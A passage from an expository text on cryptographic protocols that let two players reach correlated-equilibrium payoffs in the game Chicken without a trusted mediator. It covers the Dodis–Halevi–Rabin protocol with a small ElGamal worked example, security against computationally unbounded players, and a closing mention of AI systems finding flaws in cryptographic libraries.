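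The Preparer next encrypts the agreed list in a fixed way that both players can reproduce, re-randomises every ciphertext, shuffles the pairs and sends the resulting list. He must also prove that he did this, so he re-randomises and shuffles that list once more and sends the extra list. The Chooser tosses a coin. On heads, the Preparer reveals how he got the extra list from the list he sent first, and on tails, how he got it from the agreed list.

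Together, the two answers would show how to get from the agreed list to the one the Preparer sent. A Preparer who sent a false list can therefore give at most one of them, so the Chooser catches him with probability at least 1/2. An honest Preparer reveals no secrets, because each answer alone shows only a fresh random shuffle. After 40 repetitions, a cheating Preparer escapes detection with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

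Running the repetitions one after another would take many messages. If they all ran at once, a dishonest Chooser could tailor his questions to the extra lists, and the proof might no longer be zero-knowledge. Dodis and colleagues therefore have him commit to his coin tosses beforehand. The proof then takes five messages: the Preparer sends a key for the commitments, the Chooser commits, the Preparer sends the extra lists, the Chooser opens his commitments, and the Preparer answers. The Preparer's last message also contains a trapdoor to the commitment scheme, which lets its holder open a commitment to any value. The security proof uses the trapdoor to show that the Preparer really knows his shuffle.

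The Chooser now picks a position ℓ and sends only e, the re-randomised copy of c_ℓ. He proves that e comes from the list, because otherwise he could again send his own encryption of C. To do this, he re-randomises and shuffles the entire first column. Depending on a coin toss, he then reveals either how the new column arose from the old one or which entry of the new column matches e. His proof only has to conceal which position he used, a weaker requirement than zero knowledge. He can therefore run all repetitions at once in three messages, and the Preparer does not have to commit to anything.

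After decrypting e, the Preparer opens the whole second column by sending, for each position, the Chooser's action and the random number used to encrypt it. The Chooser repeats the encryption at position ℓ and accepts the action if the result matches d_ℓ. The blinded ciphertext f is no longer needed, and dropping it also closes the loophole of blinding the wrong column. The Chooser learns nothing new about the Preparer's action from the opened column, because he already knew the list and, where his own action appears several times, he cannot tell which copy belongs to which pair.

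In the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol, the Chooser checks only the entry at his own position, but he should check them all. Suppose the punishment would hurt the Preparer less than one of the actions the Chooser may be told to play. The Preparer could then send false openings for exactly the positions with that action. The Chooser would notice only if he had picked one of them, so he would switch to the punishment just when the Preparer prefers it. The weakened mediator in the proof rules this out, because there the row player must decide whether to halt without knowing what the other player would have been told. In Chicken the Preparer gains nothing from false openings, since a Chooser who was going to be told D dares either way. In other games the Preparer can gain, and checking the other n − 1 entries prevents this.

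Only the Preparer can look at his advice and then leave the Chooser without any, by refusing to open the column, but the threat of punishment deters him from doing so.

### A run with small numbers

This example uses ElGamal encryption with multiplication modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 4 take 11 different values before they repeat. The row player, who is the Preparer, picks the secret exponent 7 and publishes 4⁷ = 8 as his public key.

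| r | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4ʳ | 4 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| 8ʳ | 8 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

To encrypt a message m, a player picks a random exponent r and computes (4ʳ, 8ʳ·m). The Preparer decrypts (s, t) by dividing t by s⁷, which equals 8ʳ. To re-randomise (s, t), anyone can pick a new exponent r′ and compute (s·4^r′, t·8^r′), which adds r′ to the old exponent. The number 2 stands for C and 3 for D, and both are powers of 4. Anyone could detect an encrypted code that was not, because the 11th power of t is 1 if the message is a power of 4 and 22 if it is not.

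The column player, as the Chooser, checks that 23 and 11 are prime, that 23 = 2·11 + 1, and that 4¹¹ = 1. He should also check that 8¹¹ = 1, because if the key were outside the table, re-randomised ciphertexts could reveal partial information about the old exponent.

The Preparer shuffles the list and encrypts it with random exponents. The Chooser sees only the last two columns of this table.

| Position | Pair | Exponents | c | d |
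|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (D,C) | 2 and 5 | (16, 8) | (12, 9) |
| 2 | (C,C) | 9 and 3 | (13, 18) | (18, 12) |
| 3 | (C,D) | 4 and 8 | (3, 4) | (9, 12) |

A single ciphertext illustrates one round of the shuffle proof. The Preparer re-randomises (3, 4) with exponent 3 to get (3·18, 4·6) = (8, 1), and puts the result somewhere in the extra list. On heads, he reveals that (8, 1) came from position 3 with exponent 3. On tails, he reveals that it encrypts C with exponent 4 + 3 = 7, and the Chooser checks that (4⁷, 8⁷·2) = (8, 1). If the Chooser saw both answers, she would learn that position 3 holds C for the Preparer.

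The Chooser picks position 2 and re-randomises (13, 18) with exponent 4. He gets (13·3, 18·2) = (16, 13) and sends the pair with his proof. The Preparer computes 16⁷ = 18 and sees that 18·2 = 13, so his action is C. He cannot tell which position the pair came from, because the Chooser could also have made (16, 13) from position 3 with exponent 9.

He then opens the second column as C with exponent 5, C with exponent 3, and D with exponent 8. The Chooser confirms that (4³, 8³·2) = (18, 12) at position 2, so his action is also C. Both play C and earn 4.

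In CES-1, the Chooser would instead have obtained his action by blinding the ciphertext. With the factor 9 and exponent 1, for example, (18, 12) would become (3, 13). The Preparer would have decrypted this to 18, and the Chooser would have divided by 9 to get 2, which stands for C.

The opened column reads C, C, D, so the Chooser knows that position 2 held (C,C) or (D,C), but the two are equally likely as far as he can tell. With numbers this small, he can find the secret key by trying exponents until a power of 4 equals 8. With the exponent 7 he decrypts (13, 18). Since 13⁷ = 9 and 9·2 = 18, the Preparer was told to play C, and the Chooser can dare and get a payoff of 5. The protocol relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which implies that no bounded player can do this when the modulus is large.

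### Cost and unequal probabilities

The players can send messages from different steps together, so the whole protocol takes five message flows, the same number as the shuffle proof alone. Dodis and colleagues count about nk re-randomisations for the Preparer's proof and nk/2 on average for the Chooser's, or 3nk/2 in total, which is 180 for n = 3 and k = 40. They use k for both the key length and the number of repetitions, but in practice the key should be longer, because 40 repetitions make cheating very unlikely to succeed while a 40-bit key is easy to break.

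Unequal probabilities require more computation, because the players must list likely pairs several times. To reach expected payoffs of (3.1, 3.1) in Chicken with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, they need two copies of (C,C) and nine of each of the other two pairs, and these 20 entries take 1,200 re-randomisations. If one pair has a probability of about one in a million, the list needs about a million entries.

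Vanessa Teague addressed this problem in *Selecting Correlated Random Actions* (2004). According to *Efficient Correlated Action Selection* (Atallah, Blanton and colleagues, 2007), her protocol handles unequal probabilities better, but the work it requires can still grow like 2^L, where L is the number of bits needed to write the probabilities. The protocol guards against cheating with cut-and-choose, in which one player prepares several versions of a step and the other inspects some of them before they continue. A player can still cheat successfully with probability up to 1/σ, where σ is a parameter that must grow in proportion to the payoffs and increases the work required.

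Such a chance is not negligible, but it may be small enough for the game. In Chicken, a player who cheats successfully gets at most 5, and one who is punished gets at most 1. With σ = 2, a player who plans to cheat from the start therefore expects at most 3, less than the 10/3 he gets by obeying. Dodis and colleagues had asked whether knowing the players' incentives could make some of the proofs unnecessary, and cut-and-choose saves effort in a similar way.

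Atallah and colleagues remove the exponential growth. Their players assign each pair an interval of the numbers from 0 to 2^L − 1, with length proportional to the pair's probability. They then jointly draw a random number and find its interval by a binary search on encrypted values. For (3.1,3.1), L is 5 and the intervals have lengths 2, 9 and 9. If the players draw one of the remaining 12 of the 32 numbers, they start again. Both players shuffle the list beforehand, so the position the search returns reveals nothing about the pair.

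For m pairs, the work needed to withstand cheating grows in proportion to m·L. General-purpose secure computation achieves the same rate, so the protocol has a clear asymptotic advantage over it only when players are honest but curious, a case that Atallah and colleagues consider of limited practical value. They also omit the security proof for the version that withstands cheating. In that version, the players share the secret key and both see the two final recommendations in encrypted form, so a player who could break the encryption would learn the other's action. When the probabilities are equal, as in the best fair equilibrium of Chicken, Atallah and colleagues still recommend the protocol of Dodis and colleagues.

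### Newer protocols on blockchains

Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria*, present two protocols in which a blockchain smart contract replaces the mediator and each player still learns only his own action. They report that both protocols are secure and have affordable transaction fees.

In the first protocol, one player's action is determined by a secret random number, which she obtains from a separate contract that she cannot manipulate. The players then determine the other player's action by oblivious transfer. In the transfer that Barakbayeva and colleagues describe, the receiver's choice stays hidden from the sender no matter how much computing power the sender has, but the other items stay hidden from the receiver only if a computational assumption holds. The second protocol uses short zero-knowledge proofs and lowers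 the fees when the players have many actions.

The deposit scheme of Hubáček and Yeo, which publishes its advice, can support payoffs that no mediator could. In Chicken, the contract could always recommend (C,C) and take a deposit of 2 from each player. A player who dares would gain 1 in the game but lose his deposit, so both would comply and get 4. After the game, each player must report to the contract whether the other complied, and neither may see the other's report first. Hubáček and Yeo propose enforcing this with time-lock puzzles, encrypted messages that take a set amount of computation to open. A player with far more computing power could open the other's report early, so this scheme also depends on limits on the players' computing power.

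## Giving the unbounded player the right role

In the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol, the Preparer encrypts the list of action pairs under his own key, so a Chooser who can break the encryption learns the Preparer's secrets. The Chooser's only secret is the position he picks, and in a careful implementation no amount of computing can extract it from his messages. Unbounded computing power is therefore a large advantage for the Chooser and almost none for the Preparer. If the players know which of them is unbounded, they should make him the Preparer, and they can then keep everything the mediator offered.

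### What an unbounded Chooser can do

Suppose the row player is again the Preparer and the column player the Chooser, and they aim for the payoffs (10/3,10/3) in Chicken. An unbounded Chooser can compute the secret key from the public key and decrypt the whole list before he picks. He then picks the entry that holds (C,D), where the Preparer yields and he dares. The Preparer's checks do not catch him, because he only has to prove that his ciphertext comes from the list, and nothing in the protocol tests whether he picked it at random. The Preparer is told to play C, does so and gets 1, while the Chooser gets 5.

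A Preparer who knows all this still has no reason to disobey, because against a Chooser who dares, he earns 1 from C and 0 from D. The protocol has let the Chooser select his favourite Nash equilibrium.

The players could stop the Chooser from steering the draw by having him commit to a number before the Preparer announces another. He would then prove that he used the position given by their sum, wrapping around at the end of the list. His position would be random, but he could still read the Preparer's advice. The same would be true if he broke the key only after sending his ciphertext and before choosing his action. In both cases he dares whenever the Preparer's advice is C, so the players end in (C,D) with probability 2/3 and in (D,C) with probability 1/3.

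The bounded Preparer obeys here too. If he hears D, the Chooser yields, so daring earns him 5 instead of 4. If he hears C, the Chooser is certain to dare, so yielding earns him 1 instead of 0. The outcome is an unequal lottery over two Nash equilibria. The Preparer's average of 7/3 is below the 2.5 he would get if both players tossed their own coins without talking.

| Who is unbounded | Preparer's payoff | Chooser's payoff |
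|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| The Chooser, who reads the advice after a random draw | 7/3 | 11/3 |
| The Chooser, who reads the list before he picks | 1 | 5 |
| The Preparer, against a Chooser who makes the checks below | 10/3 | 10/3 |

The same loss can occur in other games. If the Chooser can read the Preparer's action a, and neither player wants to deviate, then the Chooser plays only best replies to a. The Preparer may not know which of them to expect, but a is a best reply to the mixture he faces. So a and that mixture form a Nash equilibrium, and the protocol produces a lottery over such equilibria. No version of the protocol that lets an unbounded Chooser read the Preparer's action can achieve payoffs outside the convex hull of the Nash equilibrium payoffs.

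### A checklist for an unbounded Preparer

With the roles reversed, the Preparer can decrypt everything, but he already knows the list because he made it. He would like to learn which position the Chooser picked. Given the ciphertext e that the Chooser sends back, every position that holds the Preparer's action is equally likely, because exactly one re-randomising exponent leads from each of them to e. He therefore learns only what a mediator would have told him. Dodis and colleagues remark that "the security of the Chooser relies on an information-theoretic argument".

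That remark does not show that the protocol is safe against an unbounded Preparer. Dodis and colleagues assume two bounded players throughout, and they omit the security proof for CES-2, the version for players who may cheat. An implementer has to check five points.

1. The encryption must bind perfectly. ElGamal encryption does. The first half of a ciphertext, gʳ, determines r, and the second half, hʳ·m, then determines the message m, so an unbounded Preparer has no second opening to find. The alternative in the paper, Goldwasser–Micali encryption, encrypts a bit b as yᵇr² modulo n, and it binds only if y is not a square modulo n. If y is a square, then so is every ciphertext, and the Preparer can open each one as 0 or as 1.

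2. The Chooser must be able to verify the key without assuming any limit on the Preparer. With ElGamal he tests the numbers himself. To the tests in the paper he should add the one mentioned earlier, that the public key h is a power of g. He should also use fresh random numbers in his primality tests, since a Preparer can construct a composite number that passes a fixed set of them. With Goldwasser–Micali the Preparer has to prove that y is not a square. In the basic form of this proof, the Chooser sends some random squares and some random squares multiplied by y, and the Preparer says which are which. If y were a square, the two kinds would have the same distribution, and even an unbounded Preparer could only guess.

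3. The proof that the list is a shuffle of the agreed one must be sound against any prover. It is, provided that the Preparer cannot foresee the Chooser's coin tosses, so the Chooser's commitment to them must hide them statistically. Dodis and colleagues do specify a commitment of this kind. They also let the Preparer supply its key, however, and do not say how the Chooser should check it.

4. The Chooser's own proof must hide his position statistically. The paper asks only for a witness-hiding proof, which is too weak a condition, although the proof it actually gives is strong enough.

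5. The Chooser must check every opening in the second column and not only his own, as explained earlier.

The missing key check in the third point has a known solution. *Multiparty Computations Ensuring Privacy of Each Party's Input* (Chaum, Damgård and van de Graaf, 1988) compares two commitment schemes that hide perfectly when the receiver has formed the key correctly. In one, the key is a product of two secret primes. The sender cannot verify the key's form without help, and the known proofs leave a small probability that it is wrong. The receiver can instead reveal the primes after the protocol, but that is too late to prevent the harm from a bad key.

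The other scheme uses a prime modulus, a generator g and a number u, and commits to a bit b as uᵇgʳ with random r. Since gʳ is equally likely to be any power of g, the product reveals nothing about b. If the sender knows the factors of the modulus minus one, he can verify the modulus and the generator himself. This scheme suits the shuffle proof because the Preparer can pick u = gᵗ and keep t as the trapdoor the proof requires. He reveals t in his last message, so the players need a new u for every run, even if they reuse the encryption key.

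Replacing the verifier's coin tosses with a hash of the prover's message, a common way to save messages, would be a mistake here because an unbounded Preparer could keep generating sets of extra lists until the hash selected only questions he could answer. If the players can exchange more messages, they can instead run the repetitions one after another. The Chooser then tosses each coin after seeing the extra list for that repetition, so he needs no commitment.

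Fourth, the Chooser's messages should have the same distribution for every position that holds the Preparer's action. Witness-hiding is too weak a requirement, because it means only that the verifier cannot use the proof to compute a complete witness, which here consists of the position and the re-randomising exponent. If the Chooser announced his position and then proved in zero knowledge that he knew the exponent, the proof would still be witness-hiding, since a bounded Preparer would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to compute the exponent. But the Preparer would know the position, and with it the Chooser's advice.

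The proof in the paper's appendix has this property, as the small example with modulus 23 shows. The Chooser took position 2 and sent e = (16, 13). For one round of his proof, he re-randomises and shuffles the first column into (8, 1), (18, 18), (12, 9). On heads he reveals how he made this column from the old one, which does not depend on his position. On tails he reveals that re-randomising e with exponent 3 gives the last entry, since (16·18, 13·6) = (12, 9) modulo 23. A Chooser who had taken position 3 and sent the same e could have produced the same new column and the same answer with the same probability, so even an unbounded Preparer, who can decrypt all these numbers, cannot tell the two cases apart. The Chooser uses fresh random numbers in each round, so running 40 rounds at once does not help the Preparer either.

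### What the unbounded Preparer can earn

If the Chooser makes all these checks, a Preparer who sends a false list passes 40 repetitions with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. If he fails, the Chooser punishes him by daring, and he gets at most 1. In Chicken, a false list therefore earns him at most 1 + 4·2⁻⁴⁰ on average. Even a single repetition would deter him, since he would expect at most (5 + 1)/2 = 3 instead of 10/3.

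If the unbounded player sends a correct list, he learns only his own action and what it implies about the Chooser's. He can then disobey or refuse to open the second column, but for the reasons given earlier, neither gives him a higher payoff than obeying. Except for a negligible chance of getting a false list accepted, his computing power gives him no advantage.

The bounded Chooser could profit only by reading the encrypted list or by changing his committed coin tosses, and hardness assumptions rule out both. The strategies therefore form a one-sided equilibrium.

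### Why the convex-hull limit does not apply

Two unbounded players who exchange plain messages cannot reach outcomes outside the convex hull. The proof of this limit does not apply to the Preparer and the Chooser, although they also exchange plain messages, because it relies on each player finding any better reply by exhaustive search, which a bounded player cannot do.

The transcript determines the Preparer's action a, since anyone with enough time can decrypt e, but the Chooser's action also depends on his hidden position. An unbounded Preparer who studies the transcript therefore learns only the mixture from which the Chooser's action comes. This mixture is the conditional distribution p(·|a) of the correlated equilibrium, and a is a best reply to it by definition. Decrypting the transcript would help the Chooser, but he cannot do it.

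In Chicken, the Preparer has nothing to gain from the transcript, whereas a Chooser who could read it would gain 1/3. By the earlier bound, the two players' possible gains must add up to at least 1/3 at the payoff (10/3,10/3). The protocol achieves this minimum and assigns all of the possible gain to the Chooser, who cannot obtain it without being able to read the transcript.

### The general claim

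The same idea works for every game if the players know which of them is unbounded. They can then reach every correlated equilibrium payoff in a one-sided equilibrium. The proof, assembled here from published parts, needs a protocol that draws an action pair from the right distribution and tells each player only his own action. The protocol must give the bounded player statistical security and the unbounded player computational security. Both players follow it, play the action they receive and respond to any deviation with minimax punishment, as in the theorem of Dodis and colleagues.

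The weakened mediator tells the unbounded player his action first and lets him halt the procedure. Statistical security means that for anything he can do in the protocol, there is something he can do with this mediator that leads to almost the same distribution of final actions. If the two distributions differ by at most ε, his expected payoffs in Chicken differ by at most 5ε, because all payoffs lie between 0 and 5. He cannot gain by any strategy with the weakened mediator, however much he computes, so his gain in the protocol is at most 5ε, which is negligible.

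The argument for the bounded player is the one given earlier for two bounded players, and it needs only computational security.

The proof needs a weaker security guarantee than the one cryptographers normally require, which is that an efficient cheater could get the same results efficiently with the mediator. Without that guarantee, the protocol might do a hard computation for him that he could use elsewhere. But in the game only the final payoff matters, and the obedience conditions hold against any use of the advice, including uses that no bounded player could compute. So the players could also use protocols where the only known way to reproduce a cheater's results with the mediator is slow, as long as nothing outside the game depends on the conversation.

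As the keys grow, the one-sided equilibrium payoffs approach the correlated equilibrium payoffs of the original game and no others. At the end of any conversation, even a bounded player can switch to another action whenever he was about to play a particular one. If neither player gains more than a negligible amount by such switches, the final actions satisfy the obedience conditions up to that amount.

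### Protocols that protect one side absolutely

Protocols with this kind of security predate the question about mediators. In 1987, Chaum and colleagues presented one for any computation that can be written as a circuit of logical gates. They believed it was the first to let a bounded participant compute securely with an unbounded one. Their introductory example is a single AND gate, which two people can use to find out whether they both want a date. If only one of them does, the other doesn't learn this.

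One AND gate is also enough to replace the mediator in Chicken. Each player gets a secret random bit and dares if it is 1. All four combinations are equally likely, and the mediator never draws only one of them, (1,1). So the players compute the AND of their bits. If it is 1, they start again with new bits. If it is 0, they play, and the three remaining combinations have probability 1/3 each. As with the mediator, a player with a 1 then knows that the other has a 0, while a player with a 0 knows nothing about the other's bit. This takes 4/3 attempts on average.

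To compute the gate, the players scramble its truth table, which has four rows.

1. The unbounded player shuffles the rows. He flips all entries in the column for his own bit if a secret bit is 1, and he flips the output entries according to further secret bits. He commits to all these secret bits.
2. He shows that he did this correctly by scrambling the original table again and letting a coin toss decide what to reveal. He shows either how he made the new table or how it relates to the first one. The players repeat this m times.
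3. The bounded player scrambles the result in the same way, with his own secret bits, and proves it too. He also re-randomises the unbounded player's commitments, because otherwise the unbounded player would recognise his rows.
4. Two public coin tosses, one for each input column, select a row of the doubly scrambled table. Each player works out his own bit by undoing his own flip.
5. Both players open the secret bits for the output of that row and so learn the AND.

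In the original version, the players select the row themselves by announcing their scrambled inputs, so that a person who wants a date can say so. In Chicken, each player would then choose to dare, so coin tosses have to select the row instead. Chaum and colleagues assume a trusted source of coin tosses and suggest replacing it with a coin-flipping protocol. That protocol must also give an unbounded player the right role. For instance, he can commit to a bit with a perfectly binding scheme and open it after the bounded player has announced his own.

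The order of the players matters for the same reason as in the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol. Whoever goes first must use commitments that the other can re-randomise. Only one of the schemes that Chaum and colleagues consider allows this. It is closely related to Goldwasser–Micali encryption, so it binds perfectly but hides only computationally. Whoever goes last can use the uᵇgʳ scheme, which hides perfectly. The unbounded player should therefore go first. His false tables go undetected through m repetitions with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, and the messages give him no information about the bounded player's secret input or the intermediate results.

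For other games, the players connect several gates, and the work grows in proportion to the number of gates. A player keeps an output private by not opening his own secret bits for it.

*On Statistical Security in Two-Party Computation* (Khurana and Mughees, 2020) reduces the number of messages, giving a general protocol in which both players get an output after five. The protocol is statistically secure against the player who gets his output first and computationally secure against the other. Even two bounded players need five messages under the usual proof method, so the stronger protection requires no extra messages. The protocol can rely on any one of three standard assumptions, including the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which also supports ElGamal encryption.

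The protocol gives both players the same output, but a small addition keeps each player's advice private. Each player also inputs a random key, and the joint output contains the two recommended actions, each encrypted with the key of the player it is meant for.

Khurana and Mughees also have to assign the roles according to computational power. Their protocol uses a garbled circuit, an encrypted circuit that one player prepares and the other evaluates without seeing the intermediate values. For general computations, the known garbled circuits that need only a few messages are not secure against an unbounded evaluator, so the player who may be unbounded has to prepare the circuit. This player also learns his output first, like the Preparer in the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol. In both protocols, the bounded player must therefore have a punishment ready in case the other stops.

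Players can also start from oblivious transfer. The general constructions need no further assumption, so each player's protection is as good as the transfer makes it. These constructions may require transfers in both directions, but a given scheme may protect the bounded player statistically only when he is the receiver. A well-known trick reverses the direction. Suppose the bounded player wants to send one of two bits x₀ and x₁, and the unbounded player wants x_c. The unbounded player picks a random bit r and offers r as item 0 and r ⊕ c as item 1, where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. The bounded player chooses item x₀ ⊕ x₁, receives a bit y and sends back x₀ ⊕ y. The unbounded player adds r and obtains x_c. If c = 0, for example, both items equal r, so y = r and he gets x₀. The bounded player is now the sender, with the same statistical protection he had as the receiver.

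Messages alone cannot statistically protect both sides of an oblivious transfer. Chaum and colleagues give an informal explanation. If the sender's other secrets are safe even from a receiver with unlimited computing power, her messages must contain enough information to determine exactly one secret. That secret must be the one the receiver picked, so an unbounded sender can work out his choice.

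### Who relies on the hardness assumption

With these roles, only the unbounded player relies on a hardness assumption, so it bears the loss if the encryption turns out to be weak. The bounded player can verify the key and the proofs without assuming that any problem is hard.

The unbounded player is also better able to manage this risk. The key is his, so he can make it as long as the bounded player's equipment can handle. He can also use his computing power to look for weaknesses in the scheme before he agrees to use it.

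## When either player might be the stronger

Making the unbounded player the Preparer works only if the players know which of them is unbounded. Someone who sends an AI system to negotiate with another may not know this. If the players take turns sending messages, no design can make up for not knowing, because every protocol for a fair lottery, or for the mediator's payoffs, has a position that an unbounded player can exploit.

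### Why one player can always force a coin flip

Suppose the players toss a coin by exchanging messages. If the result is 0, they play (D,C), which the row player prefers, and if it is 1, they play (C,D), which the column player prefers. They take turns sending messages, stop after a limited number, and always agree on the result if both are honest. The transcript then determines the result, because the players' private random bits are independent given the transcript. If the row player's bits could still change the result he computes, the two players would sometimes compute different results.

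All possible conversations form a tree. Each point is a conversation so far, and its branches are the messages an honest speaker might send next. From every point, either the row player can force 0 or the column player can force 1, which can be proved by working backwards from the ends of the tree.

The claim is true at the end of a conversation, because the result is already 0 or 1. Take an earlier point where the row player speaks, and assume that the claim holds at every point he can move to. If one of his messages leads to a point from which he can force 0, he can force 0 by sending it. If none does, the column player can force 1 whatever the row player sends, and therefore from this point too. When the column player speaks, the same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged. Repeating this step back to the start shows that one of the players can force his preferred result in the whole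 protocol.

The forcer sends only messages that an honest player might have sent, so the other player sees nothing to punish. In Chicken, the forcer gets 5 instead of 3, and the other player gets 1. The other player cannot do better by disobeying, because he would get 0 if both players dared.

To find the right messages, the forcer may have to search a tree that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A bounded player cannot do that in general, so the coin flip can be safe if the player who could force it is bounded. But the protocol determines which player could force it. In one protocol, the row player commits to a bit, the column player announces his own, the row player opens the commitment, and the result is the sum of the two bits modulo 2. If the commitment binds perfectly, an unbounded column player can read the committed bit and announce whichever bit makes the result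 1. If it hides perfectly, an unbounded row player can open the commitment to whichever bit makes the result 0.

### The same conflict outside the convex hull

A protocol that is safe whichever player is unbounded must be a one-sided equilibrium in both cases, so neither player can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating, even with unlimited computation. An equilibrium only considers deviations by one player at a time, so the protocol is also an equilibrium between two unbounded players. The limit for two unbounded players therefore applies even though only one player is unbounded, and no such protocol reaches a payoff outside the convex hull.

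In Chicken, the problem is the conflict between hiding and binding. To give both players 10/3, a protocol must draw (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) with equal probability and never (D,D). The two actions are independent given the transcript, so if a transcript left both players some chance of playing D, they would sometimes both play it. Every transcript must therefore bind at least one player to C, and an unbounded opponent can tell this from the transcript.

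The two players' possible gains add up to at least 1/3, as shown earlier, so one of them could gain at least 1/6. A designer can only decide how to divide the total between the players, and the Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol gives all of it to the Chooser.

Running the protocol twice with the roles exchanged and combining the results does not help, because the combination is itself a protocol with alternating messages. Nor does it help to ask the players which of them is stronger. A player can prove that he is strong by solving a hard problem, even without revealing his method. Google similarly kept its quantum attack circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of its estimates of what an attack would require, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026). But a player cannot prove that he is weak, since a strong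 player can always fail on purpose. In Chicken he has a reason to, because he earns 10/3 as the Preparer but 5 as the Chooser.

### Messages sent at the same moment

The forcing argument applies only when one player sends a message after seeing the other's. If both send their messages simultaneously, the players can still achieve every convex-hull payoff without any computational assumption.

The earlier lottery with random bits extends to unequal odds. Suppose the players want the expected payoffs (4,2), which they get by playing (D,C) with probability 3/4 and (C,D) with probability 1/4. Each player sends a number from 0 to 3, and they add them modulo 4. They play (D,C) if the sum is 0, 1 or 2 and (C,D) if it is 3. As with the bits, neither player can bias the result if the other chooses at random. A missing or invalid number counts as 0. For other lotteries, the players use a larger range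 of numbers and divide the sums between the Nash equilibria in proportion to their probabilities.

Neither player can gain from more computing power here, so the players don't need to know who is stronger. The fair lottery gives each of them 3, which is 1/3 less than the 10/3 they would get with the mediator. They do have to make sure that their messages are simultaneous, because a player who sees the other's number before sending his own can choose the sum and raise his payoff from 3 to 5.

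Simultaneity is therefore a physical assumption. It depends on clocks, distances or equipment to stop a player from reading the other's message before sending his own. Encryption cannot replace these safeguards, because the stronger player might be able to decrypt the other's message first.

### Choosing under uncertainty

If the players cannot ensure simultaneity, they can still compare the risks. Suppose the row player is the Preparer and believes that the column player can break the encryption with probability p. A Chooser who succeeds picks the entry (C,D), which leaves the Preparer with 1. The Preparer's expected payoff is then

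(1 − p) · 10/3 + p · 1 = 10/3 − 7p/3.

This is more than the 3 he would get from a fair lottery only if p is below 1/7 (about 14%). It is more than the 2.5 he would get from the mixed equilibrium, which needs no communication, only if p is below 5/14 (about 36%).

The suspicion does not undermine the protocol once it has started. A Preparer who hears D knows that the Chooser will yield. If he hears C, the suspicion raises his probability that the Chooser will dare to (1 + 2p)/(2 + p). At p = 1/7 this is 0.6, so he expects 2.2 from yielding and 2 from daring. He therefore strictly prefers to obey, whereas without the suspicion he would be indifferent.

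The threshold of 1/7, unlike that of 5/14, applies only if the alternative is a lottery whose outcome the column player cannot force. If the players had to toss the coin by alternating messages, and the column player could force the outcome with the same probability p, the lottery would be worth 3 − 2p to the row player. The Dodis–Halevi–Rabin protocol would then be worth (1 − p)/3 more to him than the lottery for every p below 1.

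For other games, let m be the Preparer's payoff if the encryption holds, w his payoff if it fails and f his payoff from the best safe alternative. If f lies between w and m, the protocol is worth the risk if

p < (m − f)/(m − w).

When either player might be able to break the encryption, the one more likely to be able to should be the Preparer, because breaking it does no harm in that role. Suppose the row player has a 0.3 probability of being able to break it and the column player has a 0.02 probability. The exposed player's expected payoff is about 3.29 if the row player is the Preparer, but 2.63 if the roles are swapped.

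The other player's willingness to be the Chooser should not reassure the Preparer. A Chooser expects 10/3 if it cannot break the encryption and 5 if it can, so it would accept the role either way.

The Preparer loses less if the Chooser can read his advice but not influence the draw. The players can arrange this by having the Chooser commit to a number before the Preparer announces another, as described earlier.

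| What a Chooser who breaks the encryption can do | Preparer's expected payoff | Better than 3 if | Better than 2.5 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any entry | 10/3 − 7p/3 | p < 1/7 | p < 5/14 |
| Only read the advice after a random draw | 10/3 − p | p < 1/3 | p < 5/6 |

The extra step in the second row protects the Preparer from an unbounded Chooser, but it removes the protection that the original protocol gave the Chooser against an unbounded Preparer. The commitment must be statistically binding to stop an unbounded Chooser from changing his number, so an unbounded Preparer can read the number from it. The Preparer can then announce the number that leads to the entry (D,C), where he dares and the Chooser yields.

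### How long the secret has to last

In a one-shot game, the encryption has to hold only until both players have moved. A Chooser who recovers the key after that can no longer act on what he learns, so the probability p should count only attacks that finish in time.

Most users of encryption have a harder problem than the players in Chicken, where the Preparer's advice becomes worthless to an attacker as soon as the players act. A medical record or a state secret may still be sensitive in twenty years. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies store encrypted data that they hope to read in the future, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

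There are two deadlines within the protocol. If the Chooser breaks the key before he picks a position, he can select his favourite entry and the Preparer loses 7/3. If he succeeds only later but still before he acts, he can read the advice and the Preparer loses 1 on average. With probabilities p₁ and p₂ for these two cases, the Preparer expects

10/3 − 7p₁/3 − p₂.

The players can limit the time available for an attack. The Preparer should publish a fresh key just before the talk, although Dodis and colleagues allow him to use one key for many runs. He should also set a time limit for each reply and treat a late one as a deviation, since a Chooser could otherwise stall until his attack finishes. With ElGamal encryption, a new modulus is also useful. Most of the computation in the best known attacks on discrete logarithms for large primes depends only on the modulus, so an attacker can start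 on a widely used modulus years before the Preparer chooses his key.

Breaking the encryption raises the Chooser's payoff from 10/3 to at most 5, so in a single game he has no reason to attack if the effort outweighs a gain of 5/3. He may still have reason to do so if he can use the same attack elsewhere, because the effort of finding it is then spread over many targets.

### Flaws that AI systems have found in software

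To estimate p, the Preparer needs evidence about what his opponent can break. As of early December 2026, nobody had published a case of an AI system breaking a standard assumption, such as the hardness of factoring or the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, at the key lengths in use. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. However, AI systems have found many flaws in cryptographic software, and such flaws can let an attacker get around a hard problem.

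Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) notes that a startup called AISLE found all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in the January release of OpenSSL, a library that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Some had been in the code since 1998. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview also found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries. The algorithms were sound, but programmers had implemented them incorrectly.

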